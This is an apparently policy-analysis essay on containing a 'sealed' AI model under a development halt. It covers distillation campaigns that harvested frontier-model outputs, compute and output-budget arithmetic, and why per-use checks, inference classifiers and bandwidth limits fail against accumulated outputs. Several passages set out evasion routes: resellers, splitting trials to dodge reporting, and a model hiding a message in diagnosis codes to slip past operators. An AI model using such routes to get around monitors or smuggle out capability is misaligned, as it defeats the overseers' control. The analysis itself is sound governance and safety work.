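Epoch AI estimated the benefit by comparing the models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 with other models of similar ability. Distillation had saved several times the pre-training compute on doctoral-level science questions and multiple orders of magnitude on competition mathematics. Such a wide gap between the two tests suggests that these figures reflect the tests more than general ability. For broader ability, Epoch AI had only indirect evidence, such as Olmo 3, which outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth as many tokens, partly because of distillation. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation could make a developer's compute several times more effective, but probably not the ten times needed to match the leading American companies.

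The changing gap between American and Chinese models doesn't obviously support the agencies either. SCSP compared the two countries' best scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. The gap fell from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. So most of the catching up came before or around the start of the campaigns the agencies describe, and the Chinese companies then lost ground. Earlier harvesting may have gone unrecorded, though, and the gap might have grown more without the later campaigns. SCSP warns that the narrowing gap doesn't prove that harvesting caused it, and that the scores can't show which gains came from harvesting.

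CNAS concedes much the same in a section on open challenges. Even if someone paid to train the same model twice, analysts would still lack the Chinese company's starting model and its other training data, and the harvested text is scattered across several American providers. Comparing finished models doesn't help either. Chinese models do relatively well on science and programming tests and worse on abstract puzzles, but that could be because the first kind of skill is easier to harvest or because the companies spent their limited computing on skills that customers pay for.

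American officials have made a more modest claim. Kratsios wrote in an April memo that the copies don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). On present evidence, harvesting probably saved these companies time and money and gave them a quick start in some fields, which is much less than "critical core" implies.

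### What this means for a sealed model

A sealed model would have few users, and its keeper would know who they are. Most of the evasion in these cases relied on false identities and resellers, which would rarely work against a keeper who admits only vetted people. The keeper also wouldn't be selling anything. Anthropic has strong reasons to stop competitors from copying Claude, but it still has to admit millions of strangers, and it can't slow down every heavy user without losing good customers. A sealed model is therefore unlikely to leak anything like 28.8 million exchanges in six weeks.

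Each answer could also be more or less useful during a halt. The companies in these cases could follow up the harvested data with as much reinforcement learning as their chips allowed. During a halt, companies couldn't legally do much of that, which would limit what they could build on the answers. But they would also have fewer other ways to improve, so a small collection of good answers might be more useful to them than it is now.

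The campaigns also show that restricting only the strongest model has a limit, since rivals can still harvest weaker ones. Anthropic has kept its Mythos models to selected users since April. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that by the end of September Anthropic was warning that Z.AI's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. The agencies list GPT-5.5, which was on general sale, among the models that Z.AI harvested. Z.AI seems to have taken less than six months to rival Mythos at hacking, whether by harvesting weaker models, by its own research or by both.

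The providers' difficulty in seeing the pattern is the part of these cases that best applies to a sealed model. According to CNAS, developers can see almost everything that happens on their own services. Resellers also can't hide a prompt from the model that has to answer it. But individual prompts revealed little. Anthropic published an approximation of one, which asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully. A hospital or a bank might send the same prompt. It became suspicious only when variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. In OpenAI's case, an investigator who looked at one typical user over the two busiest days would have found about four prompts.

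Each provider also saw only part of a rival's requests. A company can spread its requests over Claude, GPT and Gemini, and it can reach the same model through several cloud services. When a customer uses Claude through Amazon, the request goes to Amazon, which promises not to share the inputs or outputs with Anthropic. The keeper of a sealed model would see every request if they all passed through one office. If a treaty let several hospitals, universities and security agencies each run their own access, the keeper would have to combine their records to see what Anthropic saw.

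Providers often recognized the harvesting late. Google reports stopping the campaign against it in real time, but OpenAI took 27 days from the first signs, and the Alibaba traffic ran for about six weeks. Closing the accounts by then prevents further collection, but the rivals keep the outputs they already have.

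## How much output and computing a transfer needs

Governments could try to limit leakage from a sealed model by capping the total amount of text that may leave it (an output budget) or the amount of computing anyone outside may use to train on that text. Rough calculations show how much each limit would achieve. Many of the assumptions could be wrong by a factor of two or more, but the quantities differ so widely that such errors usually don't matter.

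### How big the outputs are

Suppose the sealed model has a trillion weights of one byte each, so it fills a terabyte, and that a token takes up four bytes, which is about right for plain English text. The table compares the weights with various outputs that could carry capability out of the model.

| Item | Tokens | Size |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | – | 1 terabyte |
| Text from the campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026 | 150 to 400 billion | 0.6 to 1.6 terabytes |
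| DeepSeek-R1's training examples, Epoch AI's estimate | 6.4 billion | 26 gigabytes |
| The same examples, DeepSeek's count | 4.3 billion | 17 gigabytes |
| A hospital's 200,000 explained diagnoses | 200 million | 0.8 gigabytes |
| A thousand long worked solutions | 6 million | 24 megabytes |
| 80,000 pass-or-fail grades | – | 10 kilobytes |
| A research idea written up on two pages | 1,000 | 4 kilobytes |

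The campaign figure is Lambert's estimate for Interconnects. Epoch AI estimated 6.4 billion tokens by assuming about 800,000 examples of 8,000 tokens each. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the true average as 5,355 tokens, so the set was about a third smaller than Epoch AI estimated. DeepSeek also used these examples to train its smaller students. The worked solutions in the table are as long as the average mathematics example in that set, and the diagnoses have 1,000 tokens each.

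Only the campaigns produced as much data as the weights contain. DeepSeek's examples would take up less than 1/50 of the space the weights do, and the thousand solutions about 1/40,000.

### What an output budget can stop

An output budget works well against smuggling the weights out through the model's answers. At 10 gigabytes a year, this would take 100 years, or 50 if the thief first compressed each weight to half a byte. But the same budget allows 2.5 billion tokens of ordinary answers a year. At that rate, approved users could collect as much text as DeepSeek's examples contain in under two years, or 400 sets of a thousand long solutions in one year.

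A thief who obtains only 1% of a model's answers may already have the most useful part, because a student model often learns most from the first examples. By contrast, 1% of the weights would not run. *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning Distillation* (2026) reports how two students improved as their training set grew from 16,500 examples to 88,900. The weaker student's average on five tests rose from 71.8% to 79.7%, but the last two increases in the set's size added only 0.3 and 0.4 points. The other student, which specialised in mathematics, rose from 77.9% to 80.6%. In the *s1* experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues, training on the full set took 394 chip-hours, against 7 for the selected thousand examples, and the resulting model solved one more AIME problem.

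The *s1* result is compatible with Lambert's doubts about DeepSeek's small sample of Claude's answers. DeepSeek already had a strong reasoning model and plenty of its own examples, so a few more would add little, but the *s1* student had never been trained on such examples. A small leak therefore helps most when people are behind but have a good model to start from.

To stop a thousand long solutions from getting out, the keeper would have to set the budget below 24 megabytes for the model's entire life. If ten researchers shared that budget over one working year, each would get about 2,400 tokens per day, less than half of one long solution, and nothing would be left for later years. The model would be nearly useless for most safety research. Yet the budget would still have room for hundreds of sets of 80,000 grades, or thousands of short research ideas.

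Budgets look more effective against skills that take a long time to demonstrate. CNAS contrasts problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve with problems that take 10 million. A thousand full records of the longer problems would contain 10 billion tokens and fill 40 gigabytes, more than DeepSeek's set of examples. If governments were worried about the ability to run a software project for days, a modest budget might block most of the demonstrations. But the user might not need the full record, since a finished program or a short account of what worked would take up far less space.

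### How much computing the student needs

Training a student takes approximately this many operations:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters, the weights that the student uses for each token, and D is the number of tokens it trains on, counting repeats. Processing a token takes about two operations per active weight (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. The rule leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text.

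Many large models use only a small fraction of their weights for each token. DeepSeek-V3, the model from which DeepSeek built R1, has 671 billion weights, most of them in groups called experts. For each token, each layer that has experts uses one shared expert and eight chosen from 256 others, so only 37 billion weights are active.

For a student with 37 billion active parameters, Epoch AI's estimate of the training set gives

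6 × 37 billion × 6.4 billion ≈ 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP

This is about a seventh of 10^22 FLOP, the threshold above which the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would require developers to report a training run. It would take about a day on sixteen H100 chips running at half their top speed, a rate the drafters call realistic but optimistic.

The next table repeats this calculation for other amounts of text, with a student of this size and one ten times larger. Each student makes one pass through the text.

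| Text | Student with 37 billion active parameters | Time on sixteen H100s | Student with 370 billion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand long solutions | 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP | under two minutes | 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP |
| 6.4 billion tokens | 1.4 × 10^21 | about a day | 1.4 × 10^22 |
| 150 billion tokens | 3.3 × 10^22 | 24 days | 3.3 × 10^23 |
| 400 billion tokens | 8.9 × 10^22 | 65 days | 8.9 × 10^23 |

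Training the smaller student on as much text as the campaigns produced would be subject to monitoring, but would stay below the 10^23 FLOP at which the draft bans post-training. Training the larger student on that much text would be illegal, and training it on even the 6.4 billion tokens would need approval. Only training on the thousand solutions would still go unreported, because it would use far less compute than the reporting threshold.

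Real training usually goes over the examples more than once, and DeepSeek trained its students on each example two or three times. With its own count of 4.3 billion tokens, the smaller student would need 1.9 to 2.9 × 10^21 FLOP, still well under the reporting limit. Training would take 1.4 to 2.1 days at half the chips' top speed. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek reached only 23% of top speed when it trained V3, and at that rate training would take three to five days.

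The *s1* experiment provides a rough check of the formula. *m1* (2025), which applies the same recipe to medical questions, gives the number of passes over the data as five. If the *s1* examples were as long as DeepSeek's mathematics examples, the formula predicts about six minutes of training on sixteen H100s, but the training took 26 minutes. *m1* reports a few hours for a similar student and a thousand medical examples on the same number of chips. The times in the table are therefore probably several times too short for an ordinary team. But even a week of training would not be much of an obstacle, because the draft lets anyone keep up to about sixteen H100s outside monitored facilities.

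### Fitting the student into memory

Memory may be a bigger obstacle than computing. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total. DeepSeek-V3's weights would fill more than half of that at one byte each, because all 671 billion must be available even though only 37 billion are active at a time. Common training methods also store corrections and running averages for every weight, which brings the total to around 16 bytes per weight, or almost 11 terabytes for DeepSeek-V3.

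The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published the draft, has since made the memory limit explicit. Its *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that anyone with a chip cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of such memory would have to register it, even if the chips were slow. The change was meant to stop people from training a large model across many small, unregistered clusters. It would also make it harder to secretly train all the weights of a very large open model.

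A trainer could still avoid the problem by choosing a student with 37 billion weights, all active. Training it takes the same number of operations and about 600 gigabytes of memory. Muennighoff and colleagues trained a student almost that large on sixteen H100s. With a larger student, the trainer could train only a small add-on, although the student might not learn as much.

### What the sums leave out

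Developers rarely succeed at the first attempt. Epoch AI estimated that the final training runs for released models accounted for about 10% of the money OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. If distillation were equally wasteful, the example with 6.4 billion tokens would take 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP in total. Distillation would probably be less wasteful, because a distiller can follow published recipes, while OpenAI was looking for methods that nobody had tried.

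But a trainer can't tell from those recipes which student will learn well from which teacher. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) reports that teachers with 235 billion and 671 billion weights often did worse than one with 32 billion, and finds no simple rule for choosing a pair. A trainer might therefore have to try several students. The draft counts a large search over training settings as a training run, so inspectors could add up the trials in the search and might find that the total passed the reporting limit. A trainer who wanted to avoid reporting would describe each trial as a separate run.

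Reinforcement learning after distillation would take more computing. Epoch AI estimated that the first such stage of R1's development took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, but it had to guess how many attempts the model made. DeepSeek reports 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or 5.3 million attempts, which is about a hundredth of Epoch AI's guess. At 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per attempt, and with Epoch AI's allowance of eight operations per active weight instead of six, this comes to between 6 × 10^21 and 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning on this scale could therefore be above or below the reporting limit.

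Distillation alone saves a lot of chip time. DeepSeek used 101,000 chip-hours for that first stage of reinforcement learning and 5,000 to create the training examples. By the estimates above, someone who already had the examples could train the smaller student in roughly 500 to 1,800 chip-hours. Some proposed rules would add the teacher's computing to the student's total, which would make this saving harder to exploit legally.

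The campaign figures are less certain. Lambert's range covers Moonshot and MiniMax together, and DeepSeek's exchanges would add very little. At the same number of tokens per exchange, training on Moonshot's share alone would take 0.75 to 1.9 × 10^22 FLOP, which might not require a report. The companies may also have discarded much of the text. When DeepSeek made its own examples, for instance, it generated several answers to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. Such filtering reduces the computing a student needs, but it reduces the amount of text that has to leave the sealed model only if someone filters the answers before release. But a company that kept all 400 billion tokens and trained on them twice would need 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is over the threshold for the post-training ban.

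### The student has to exist already

All these sums assume that the trainer starts with a strong student. If none existed, the trainer would have to build one. DeepSeek-V3's pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens, so it took

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is over 2,000 times as much computing as reading the 6.4 billion tokens once, and more than three times the level at which the draft bans all training. Sixteen H100s running at half speed would need between six and seven years. Below the reporting limit, a trainer starting from random weights could build a model with roughly 1.5 billion weights, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens. A student that small can learn some competition mathematics, as DeepSeek's smallest one did, but it would be poorly suited to learning most of what a sealed model knows. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*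 found that even a student with 3 billion weights often did badly when it learned from R1.

However, strong students do exist. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is an open model with 1.6 trillion weights, 49 billion of them active, according to the data company Kili Technology. Training it for one pass over 6.4 billion tokens would take about 1.9 × 10^21 FLOP, though storing and training it would need a large cluster. A halt couldn't recall copies people have already downloaded, so a government that might one day have to seal a model has reason to care which open models appear before then.

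### How long a small team would take

The time it takes to collect the text depends mainly on whether people or programs ask the questions. Suppose ten people on an approved team each ask 50 questions per working day and get answers of 6,000 tokens. Together they receive 3 million tokens a day, or 750 million in a year of 250 working days. At 50 tokens per second, the speed at which Epoch AI says DeepSeek served R1, a program could collect 4.3 million tokens a day from one continuous stream of answers, more than the whole team receives.

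| Text to collect | Ten people asking by hand | Ten streams running all day | A thousand streams running all day |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand long solutions | 2 working days | 3.4 hours | 2 minutes |
| DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens | 5.7 years | 100 days | 1 day |
| 150 to 400 billion tokens | 200 to 530 years | 9.5 to 25 years | 35 to 93 days |

A team working by hand could never collect as much as the 2026 campaigns did, and would need years to match DeepSeek's examples. A rule against automated queries would therefore protect against large transfers at least as well as a fairly tight output budget. But it would do almost nothing to stop the team from collecting the thousand solutions, which would take two days and wouldn't make the team look unusually busy.

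Safety researchers would probably object to such a rule, because they need many answers to find rare failures. A test with 10,000 hard questions and eight attempts at each would produce about 480 million tokens if the answers averaged 6,000. The team would need about eight months to run it once by hand. If the researchers automated the test and took the full answers with them, nine such tests would give them as much text as DeepSeek used to train its student models.

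## Why checking that each use is permitted does not contain the model

Even a per-use check that never made a mistake would not show that a sealed model's abilities had stayed inside it. A per-use check is any procedure that confirms, one use at a time, that people used the model only as permitted. A clerk could approve each question, a program could scan each answer, or inspectors could later examine a tamper-proof log. But ten people could collect a thousand long solutions from the model in two days, and the rules might allow every question they asked. Governments would still need per-use checks, because without them approved users could ask for forbidden things.

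### The argument in steps

1. A per-use check covers one exchange, a question and its answer, and certifies that the exchange followed the rules.
2. Containment means that the receiving side does not acquire the abilities that led governments to seal the model.
3. Whether it acquires them depends on all the outputs it holds, taken together, and on what it does with them afterwards.
4. A collection of answers can do things that no single answer can. One worked solution teaches a student model almost nothing, but a thousand can change how it approaches every problem.
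5. The same collection is harmless on a disk that nobody opens, and becomes a training set when somebody trains on it.
6. So every exchange can pass the check, and deserve to pass, while the exchanges together transfer a capability.

A transfer can happen even when every recorded use was permitted, though this doesn't prove that one will. The check establishes only that each exchange followed the rules. Containment is a claim about all the exchanges together and about later events, so it doesn't follow from each exchange being permitted. Banks have a similar problem with customers who split a large cash deposit into many small ones, each below the amount that a bank must report.

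Governments could write stricter rules about which questions are permitted, but a checker couldn't enforce them by looking at each use alone. One rule could permit a question only if the total information released so far is still safe. That would help, but the checker would need a record of everything every user had received and a limit on the total. Another rule could permit a question only if nobody will train on the answer. The checker can't verify that in advance, so in practice it would have to accept the user's promise.

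### Accumulation, double purposes and later use

Checking that each use is permitted does not contain the model, because outputs accumulate, outputs produced for one purpose can often serve another, and people can use them later, when inspectors can no longer check how.

The model's keeper can see how much output has accumulated, provided that all of it passes through one office. But the keeper doesn't know how strong the student models outside are, so it is hard to tell when to stop releasing more. Limiting how much each person receives wouldn't help much, because colleagues can combine their files.

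The double purpose is harder to deal with because rules for a sealed model would probably name purposes, such as safety research or medicine, but an exchange contains only text, and the same text can serve several purposes. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that a ban on everything about cybersecurity may be easier to enforce than a ban on whatever serves offensive cyber operations. However, the broader ban would also keep defenders from using the model, and they have one of the best reasons to use it.

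Refusing every answer that looks dangerous wouldn't be enough either. *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless-looking outputs from a safeguarded model can improve another model's dangerous skills. Some traits also pass through text that shows no sign of them. For example, student models picked up a preference for wolves from lists of numbers.

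An honestly described use can still serve a second purpose. A researcher might ask a sealed model 5,000 hard questions to find out whether it hides its mistakes, and publish an honest paper on the results. The researcher's laboratory would still have 5,000 worked answers, which it could use for other purposes.

The problem of later use begins with those disks. The checker approves an answer today, but a contractor may train on it next year in another country. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about agreements in which one state gives another knowledge or resources, including access to AI systems. They say the main limit on such agreements is whether the receiving state can credibly show that it won't use what it got against the sender. They expect better technology to help only a little in the next few years.

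Part of the reason is that inspectors can confirm what they are shown much more easily than they can confirm that they have been shown everything. A laboratory can let inspectors search the computer that holds its archive and prove that no training took place there, but it can't easily prove that no other copy of the archive exists. The text from millions of exchanges takes up 10 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

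Better records could help the keeper track what permitted outputs add up to, without inspecting the recipients. Preventing later misuse would require inspectors on the receiving side. Even with inspection, the same material could still serve both permitted and forbidden purposes.

### Fifty researchers for a year

Suppose governments approve 50 researchers to study a sealed model, and each asks 200 permitted questions per working day. Over 250 working days they receive 2.5 million answers, about three quarters of the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot, even though the keeper has vetted every user and approved every question. Two hundred questions a day is one every 2.4 minutes, so the researchers presumably send many with a script, as people who test models usually do.

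The table shows the result for short and long answers. The number of readers is based on each person reading 250 words per minute for eight hours a day. The last row uses Scher and Thiergart's figure of about 1,000 tokens per second for an open model with 405 billion weights running on sixteen chips.

| | Answers of 1,000 tokens | Answers of 6,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Text received in a year | 2.5 billion tokens | 15 billion tokens |
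| Size | 10 gigabytes | 60 gigabytes |
| Full-time readers needed to read every answer | 63 | 375 |
| Time to write all the answers on sixteen chips | 29 days | 174 days |

The keeper would need more readers than there are researchers to check every exchange, so people would probably read only a sample. Suppose inspectors examine a random 1% of the year's exchanges, which is 25,000, and find no violations. They can then be about 95% confident that the true rate of violations is below 3 in 25,000, or fewer than 300 exchanges in the year. That is an excellent result for compliance.

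Now suppose all 2.5 million exchanges followed the rules. If the answers were long, the researchers would still hold more than three times as much text as DeepSeek used to train its student models. One researcher working alone would have a thousand answers after five days. If some researchers were studying how well the model judges other models' work, and each question contained eight attempts to grade, a single day's questions could produce 80,000 grades. And if the model came up with a cheaper way to train models, one answer would be enough to get that method out of the sealed environment.

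This could happen without any of the researchers planning it. A laboratory could close and another one buy its computers, or a student who worked on the project could join a company, and neither is obviously a crime. Someone could also break into an archive that nobody thought was very sensitive because every item in it had passed the check.

If the researchers were spread across ten institutions and nobody combined the records, each institution's inspector would see only 1,000 exchanges a day and could truthfully report nothing unusual.

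### What the verification proposals offer

The most developed proposal for checking how people use a model is the inference classifier, a smaller, trusted model that searches every input and output for prohibited content. AI companies already run similar filters on their own services. Scher and Thiergart adapted the idea to two countries that distrust each other. One country builds the classifier, and the other must run it in its data centres. The second country can confirm that the classifier sends back only a verdict such as "permitted" or "not permitted", and none of its secrets. That country can't see how the classifier decides, which makes the classifier harder to fool. A multinational committee, cut off from outside networks, could then examine the flagged exchanges.

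Scher and Thiergart thought that such classifiers would take a year or two to develop and would add less than a tenth to the cost of running the model. Proving that they were running could take up to four years. Every exchange would have to pass through them, so the weights would have to stay in the building and inspectors would have to monitor all the chips inside. In one version, a chip would work only after it was authorised to process a batch of inputs that the classifier had approved.

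They also argue that the classifier could miss most violations and still be useful, because a serious violation would take many queries and inspectors need to catch only one. If the classifier catches a fraction s of prohibited queries, and someone sends v of them, the chance of at least one catch is

1 − (1 − s)^v

A classifier that catches only one prohibited query in a hundred has a 99.3% chance of catching someone who sends 500 of them. This is a good argument for classifiers when the violation consists of sending prohibited queries. However, the 50 researchers send none (v = 0), so even a perfect classifier has no chance of catching them.

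False alarms wouldn't block enough answers to help either. If the classifier wrongly flagged one exchange in a thousand, it would produce ten false alarms per working day. Even if the keeper withheld all of those answers, the researchers would still receive 2,497,500 a year.

Barnett describes two ways to monitor the use of dangerous models. One is to detect prohibited work, such as AI research. The other is to confirm that chips run only approved models that aren't dangerous. The second doesn't help with a sealed model, which is dangerous by definition, so only detection is left, and it has the weakness just described.

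*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) outlines six largely independent ways for states to check each other's large-scale AI work, including security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and protection for whistleblowers. States could use these to verify a halt, for example, under which a state stops developing a dangerous model and stops deploying it on a large scale. Baker and colleagues note that further deployment would create new output data from the model, so a breach would leave evidence.

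That remark applies to a model that nobody is allowed to use. A sealed model with approved users produces new outputs every day, so the existence of new outputs does not indicate a breach. Inspectors would have to decide which outputs matter, and the remark includes no method for doing so.

Scale is another difficulty. Baker and colleagues use "large-scale" to mean work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for several months. The model in the example could write a year's worth of long answers on sixteen chips in under six months. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a leading model may be dangerous even without large-scale deployment. They think the chip features and the intercepting devices might also verify small deployments, but power meters and similar sensors would probably miss them, and whistleblowers are less reliable when only a few people are involved.

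Baker and colleagues' methods could in principle help with accumulation, because inspectors who can confirm exactly which outputs a model produced could run any agreed test on a whole year of them. But governments would first have to agree on a test. Baker and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of rules to others, and they warn that proving compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule achieves its purpose.

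Limits on data flow are even less suited to the problem. Scher and Thiergart suggested wiring chips into groups of 128 and restricting each group's outside connection to one megabit per second. This would make large training runs across groups impractically slow, because training has to move as much data as the model's weights contain, but it would still let through the much smaller amount of text that users send and receive. Copying the weights of their 405-billion-weight example through such a connection would take about 75 days. At the writing speed they assume, one group could send out as much text as DeepSeek's training examples in about six days. They acknowledge that these limits would not stop developers who came to rely mainly on models that write training data.

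### The older problem of confidential records

Statistical offices have dealt with accumulation for decades, because they want to publish useful totals from confidential records without revealing anything about any one person. Suppose an office publishes one table showing that 41 of a village's 300 adults have diabetes, and another showing that 40 of the 299 adults other than the mayor have it. Each figure covers hundreds of people, so a checker would approve either one. But anyone who subtracts one count from the other learns that the mayor has diabetes.

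*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to release data and AI models, describes the Five Safes, a framework many offices use to organise their precautions. They assess separately whether the projects, people, data, settings and outputs are safe, then judge them together. Four of the five carry over easily to a sealed model, as approved purposes, vetted users, secure rooms and checks on what leaves. "Safe data" doesn't carry over as easily. An office can remove names and addresses before analysts see the records, but the equivalent for a model would be to remove its dangerous abilities, and a keeper who could do that reliably wouldn't need to seal it.

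Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, showed how much a user can learn by accumulating permitted answers. They modelled a database as a list of n bits, for example one per patient, with 1 for those who have a certain disease. A user may pick any group of patients and ask how many of them have it. The database's operator adds some error to each answer to protect the patients. Dinur and Nissim proved that an efficient procedure can rebuild almost the whole list from the answers unless the errors are at least of the order of √n. For 10,000 patients, that means errors of around 100, up to a constant factor.

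Suppose, as an extreme case, that an attacker asks about every possible group of patients, and every answer is within E of the true count. The attacker then looks for any list of bits that fits all the answers to within E. For the group of patients this guess wrongly marks as ill, the true count is zero and the guessed count is the size of the group. Both are within E of the same published answer, so the group contains at most 2E patients. The same reasoning applies to those wrongly marked as healthy, so the guess is wrong about at most 4E patients, however many the database holds.

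The efficient procedure mattered because asking about every group would take an impossible number of questions. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, the attacker can even ask questions at random, and a surprisingly small number of answers is enough. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* quotes the general lesson from a textbook by Dwork and Roth: "Giving overly accurate answers to too many questions will inevitably destroy privacy."

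This work led to differential privacy, which lets an office track the total privacy loss from its answers. The office adds random noise so that including or leaving out one person changes the probability of any answer by at most a factor of e^ε. A small ε means strong protection. If the office gives k answers with the same ε, the total privacy loss is at most kε. With ε = 0.01, one answer shifts the odds about a person by at most about 1%. A hundred answers could shift them by a factor of e, or about 2.7, and a thousand by a factor of about 22,000. The office can decide in advance how much loss to accept, and stop answering when it reaches the limit.

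Brännvall and colleagues point out that an attacker who keeps the answers from a query service can apply a stronger method to them later. For a sealed model, that method would be a better way of training student models on its answers. A collection of answers that is too small to be dangerous this year may be large enough in three years, and the keeper will not be able to take the answers back.

The comparison fails on the most important point. *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* (Dwork and Naor, 2010) describes the aim as letting analysts learn about the population as a whole while protecting the individuals in it. The useful information and the secret information are different, so noise can hide the secret part while barely affecting the useful part. With ε = 0.01, the error in a count is typically about 100, which hides any one person but changes a national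 count of 300,000 cases by only about 0.03%.

A sealed model has no such separation, because the useful content of an answer is also what leaks. A doctor wants a correct diagnosis and a clear explanation, and so does someone training a student model. Noise that made the explanations useless for training would probably make them useless, or even dangerous, for the doctor. Nobody knows how to calculate how much capability an answer gives away, so the keeper has no equivalent of ε. Counting tokens is a poor substitute, since ten kilobytes of grades can improve a model substantially.

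Capability leaks less completely than the contents of a database. Dinur and Nissim's attacker recovers nearly every record, while a student model usually ends up weaker than its teacher. A keeper can tolerate some leakage, whereas a hospital can't publish even some of its patients' records. But the keeper then has to decide how strong a student is too strong, and can't calculate in advance when the outputs will be enough to train one that strong.

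### The strongest case for relying on checks

Defenders of checks could fairly object that a cautious keeper wouldn't let 50 people ask almost anything and take the answers home, as the example does. Suppose instead that only a few vetted people may use the model. They choose questions from a narrow menu and get answers in a fixed format. They work in a closed room, under an output budget, and a reviewer examines everything before it leaves. The table shows how well each measure blocks the three routes by which abilities can leave.

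| Measure | Training a student on answers | Making or grading training data | Taking out findings | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few users | Slows collection, but one person can gather a useful set | Little effect | Little effect | Less work gets done |
| Narrow menu of questions | Confines the student to the menu's subject | Strong if users can't submit a student's attempts | Strong outside the subject | No open-ended research |
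| Fixed answer format | Removes the reasoning but leaves the labels | Weak, because a grade is already short | Strong | No explanations |
| Closed room | Strong against bulk text | Strong if students can't leave either | Weak, because people remember ideas | Slow work that outsiders can't repeat |
| Output budget | Strong only against large collections | Weak | Weak | Fewer large tests |
| Review before release | Depends on knowing all earlier releases | Same | Depends on recognising the finding | Delay, and many expert reviewers |

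Narrow questions and fixed answer formats work much better together than separately. Someone can grade a student's attempts using only "yes" or "no" answers, so the keeper has to control the inputs too. Suppose the sealed model accepts only medical scans sent directly from a hospital's scanner and answers with one of 20 diagnosis codes. Nobody can then ask it to grade a student's attempts or improve a training procedure.

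Each code carries at most log₂ 20, or about 4.3, bits, so 2.5 million of them would come to less than 1.4 megabytes. A model working against its operators could in theory hide a two-page message in about 7,400 codes, but it would have to give wrong diagnoses to do so, and doctors would probably notice. Someone could still train a student model on the scans paired with their codes. Brännvall and colleagues note that privacy attacks can succeed even when a service returns only labels, and 2.5 million labelled scans would make an excellent training set. But the student would learn to read scans, and most governments would probably welcome that.

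This suggests a test for whether per-use checks are enough. The keeper should imagine publishing every answer the rules could allow, and ask whether anyone could do something terrible with the whole collection. If not, accumulation and later use don't matter, and the keeper only has to make sure that users stay within the rules. Limiting the model to a few permitted tasks helps only when none of them uses the dangerous skill. The scan reader passes the test, but a model that looks for flaws in critical software fails it, even if it answers only with a line number and a type of flaw, because a student model trained on those answers would learn a skill that governments may have sealed the model to contain.

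Closed rooms can protect a wider range of work. They are based on the secure environments in which researchers study health records. As Brännvall and colleagues describe it, users have defined roles, the operator logs what they do and decides how much computing they get, and users can't bring in outside data without permission. Someone reviews everything in an "airlock" before it leaves. In such a room, the 50 researchers could read as many long answers as they liked, because nobody can memorise millions of tokens of worked solutions. The room protects least against the route that needs the least text, since a researcher could memorise a two-page idea for training models more cheaply.

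The airlock works well for ordinary statistics. Trained checkers who are independent of the analyst apply rules of thumb, such as requiring each figure to be based on a minimum number of people. Machine learning models are much harder to review. Brännvall and colleagues cite interviews covering twenty secure environments, which found no guidelines, mature processes or tools for assessing them. A model is too large to inspect by eye, and it may have retained some of its training data. Safety researchers would often want to take out such models, for instance a small one that they had trained, with the sealed model's help, to detect deception.

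The reviewer could train one student with the proposed release and another without it, then compare them. This resembles a test in European privacy guidelines, which compares two versions of a release, one made with a person's records and one without. Brännvall and colleagues argue that when such a test finds nothing, it may have been too weak, and that testers should state the smallest leak they could have detected. With 1,000 test questions and two students that each get about half of them right, chance alone can easily produce a difference of four percentage points. If each month's release made a student one point better, twelve monthly tests could all find nothing while the student gained 12 points over the year. The reviewer would have to test everything released so far together, starting from the strongest student that anyone outside might have.

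With all these measures in force, a keeper could plausibly contain a sealed model that reads scans, or one that answers a short list of engineering questions. Safety researchers would lose the most under these measures, because those who study deception need to ask unexpected questions, read the model's reasoning at length, and follow up on anything odd. They could do all of this in a closed room if they took out only their conclusions. Other scientists would then have to accept those conclusions without seeing the evidence, or get clearance and go into the room themselves.

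## Hiding, shortening or altering the outputs

The keeper of a sealed model has to let answers out but can choose their form. The simplest option is to withhold the model's probabilities or its reasoning, as companies that sell access already do. A newer idea is to alter the wording so that people can use the text but a student model trained on it learns little. Most of these methods either make the answers worse for honest users or stop working once the student's trainer adapts.

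### What each form of output gives away

The most revealing output is the full list of probabilities for the next token. A written token is only one draw from that list. Alibaba's small Qwen3-0.6B model has a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens, so each token it writes carries at most about 17 bits, while the full list contains 151,936 probabilities.

Those numbers can give away part of the weights. In its last step, a language model calculates the raw scores z of all the tokens from a much shorter list of internal numbers, h:

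z = W h

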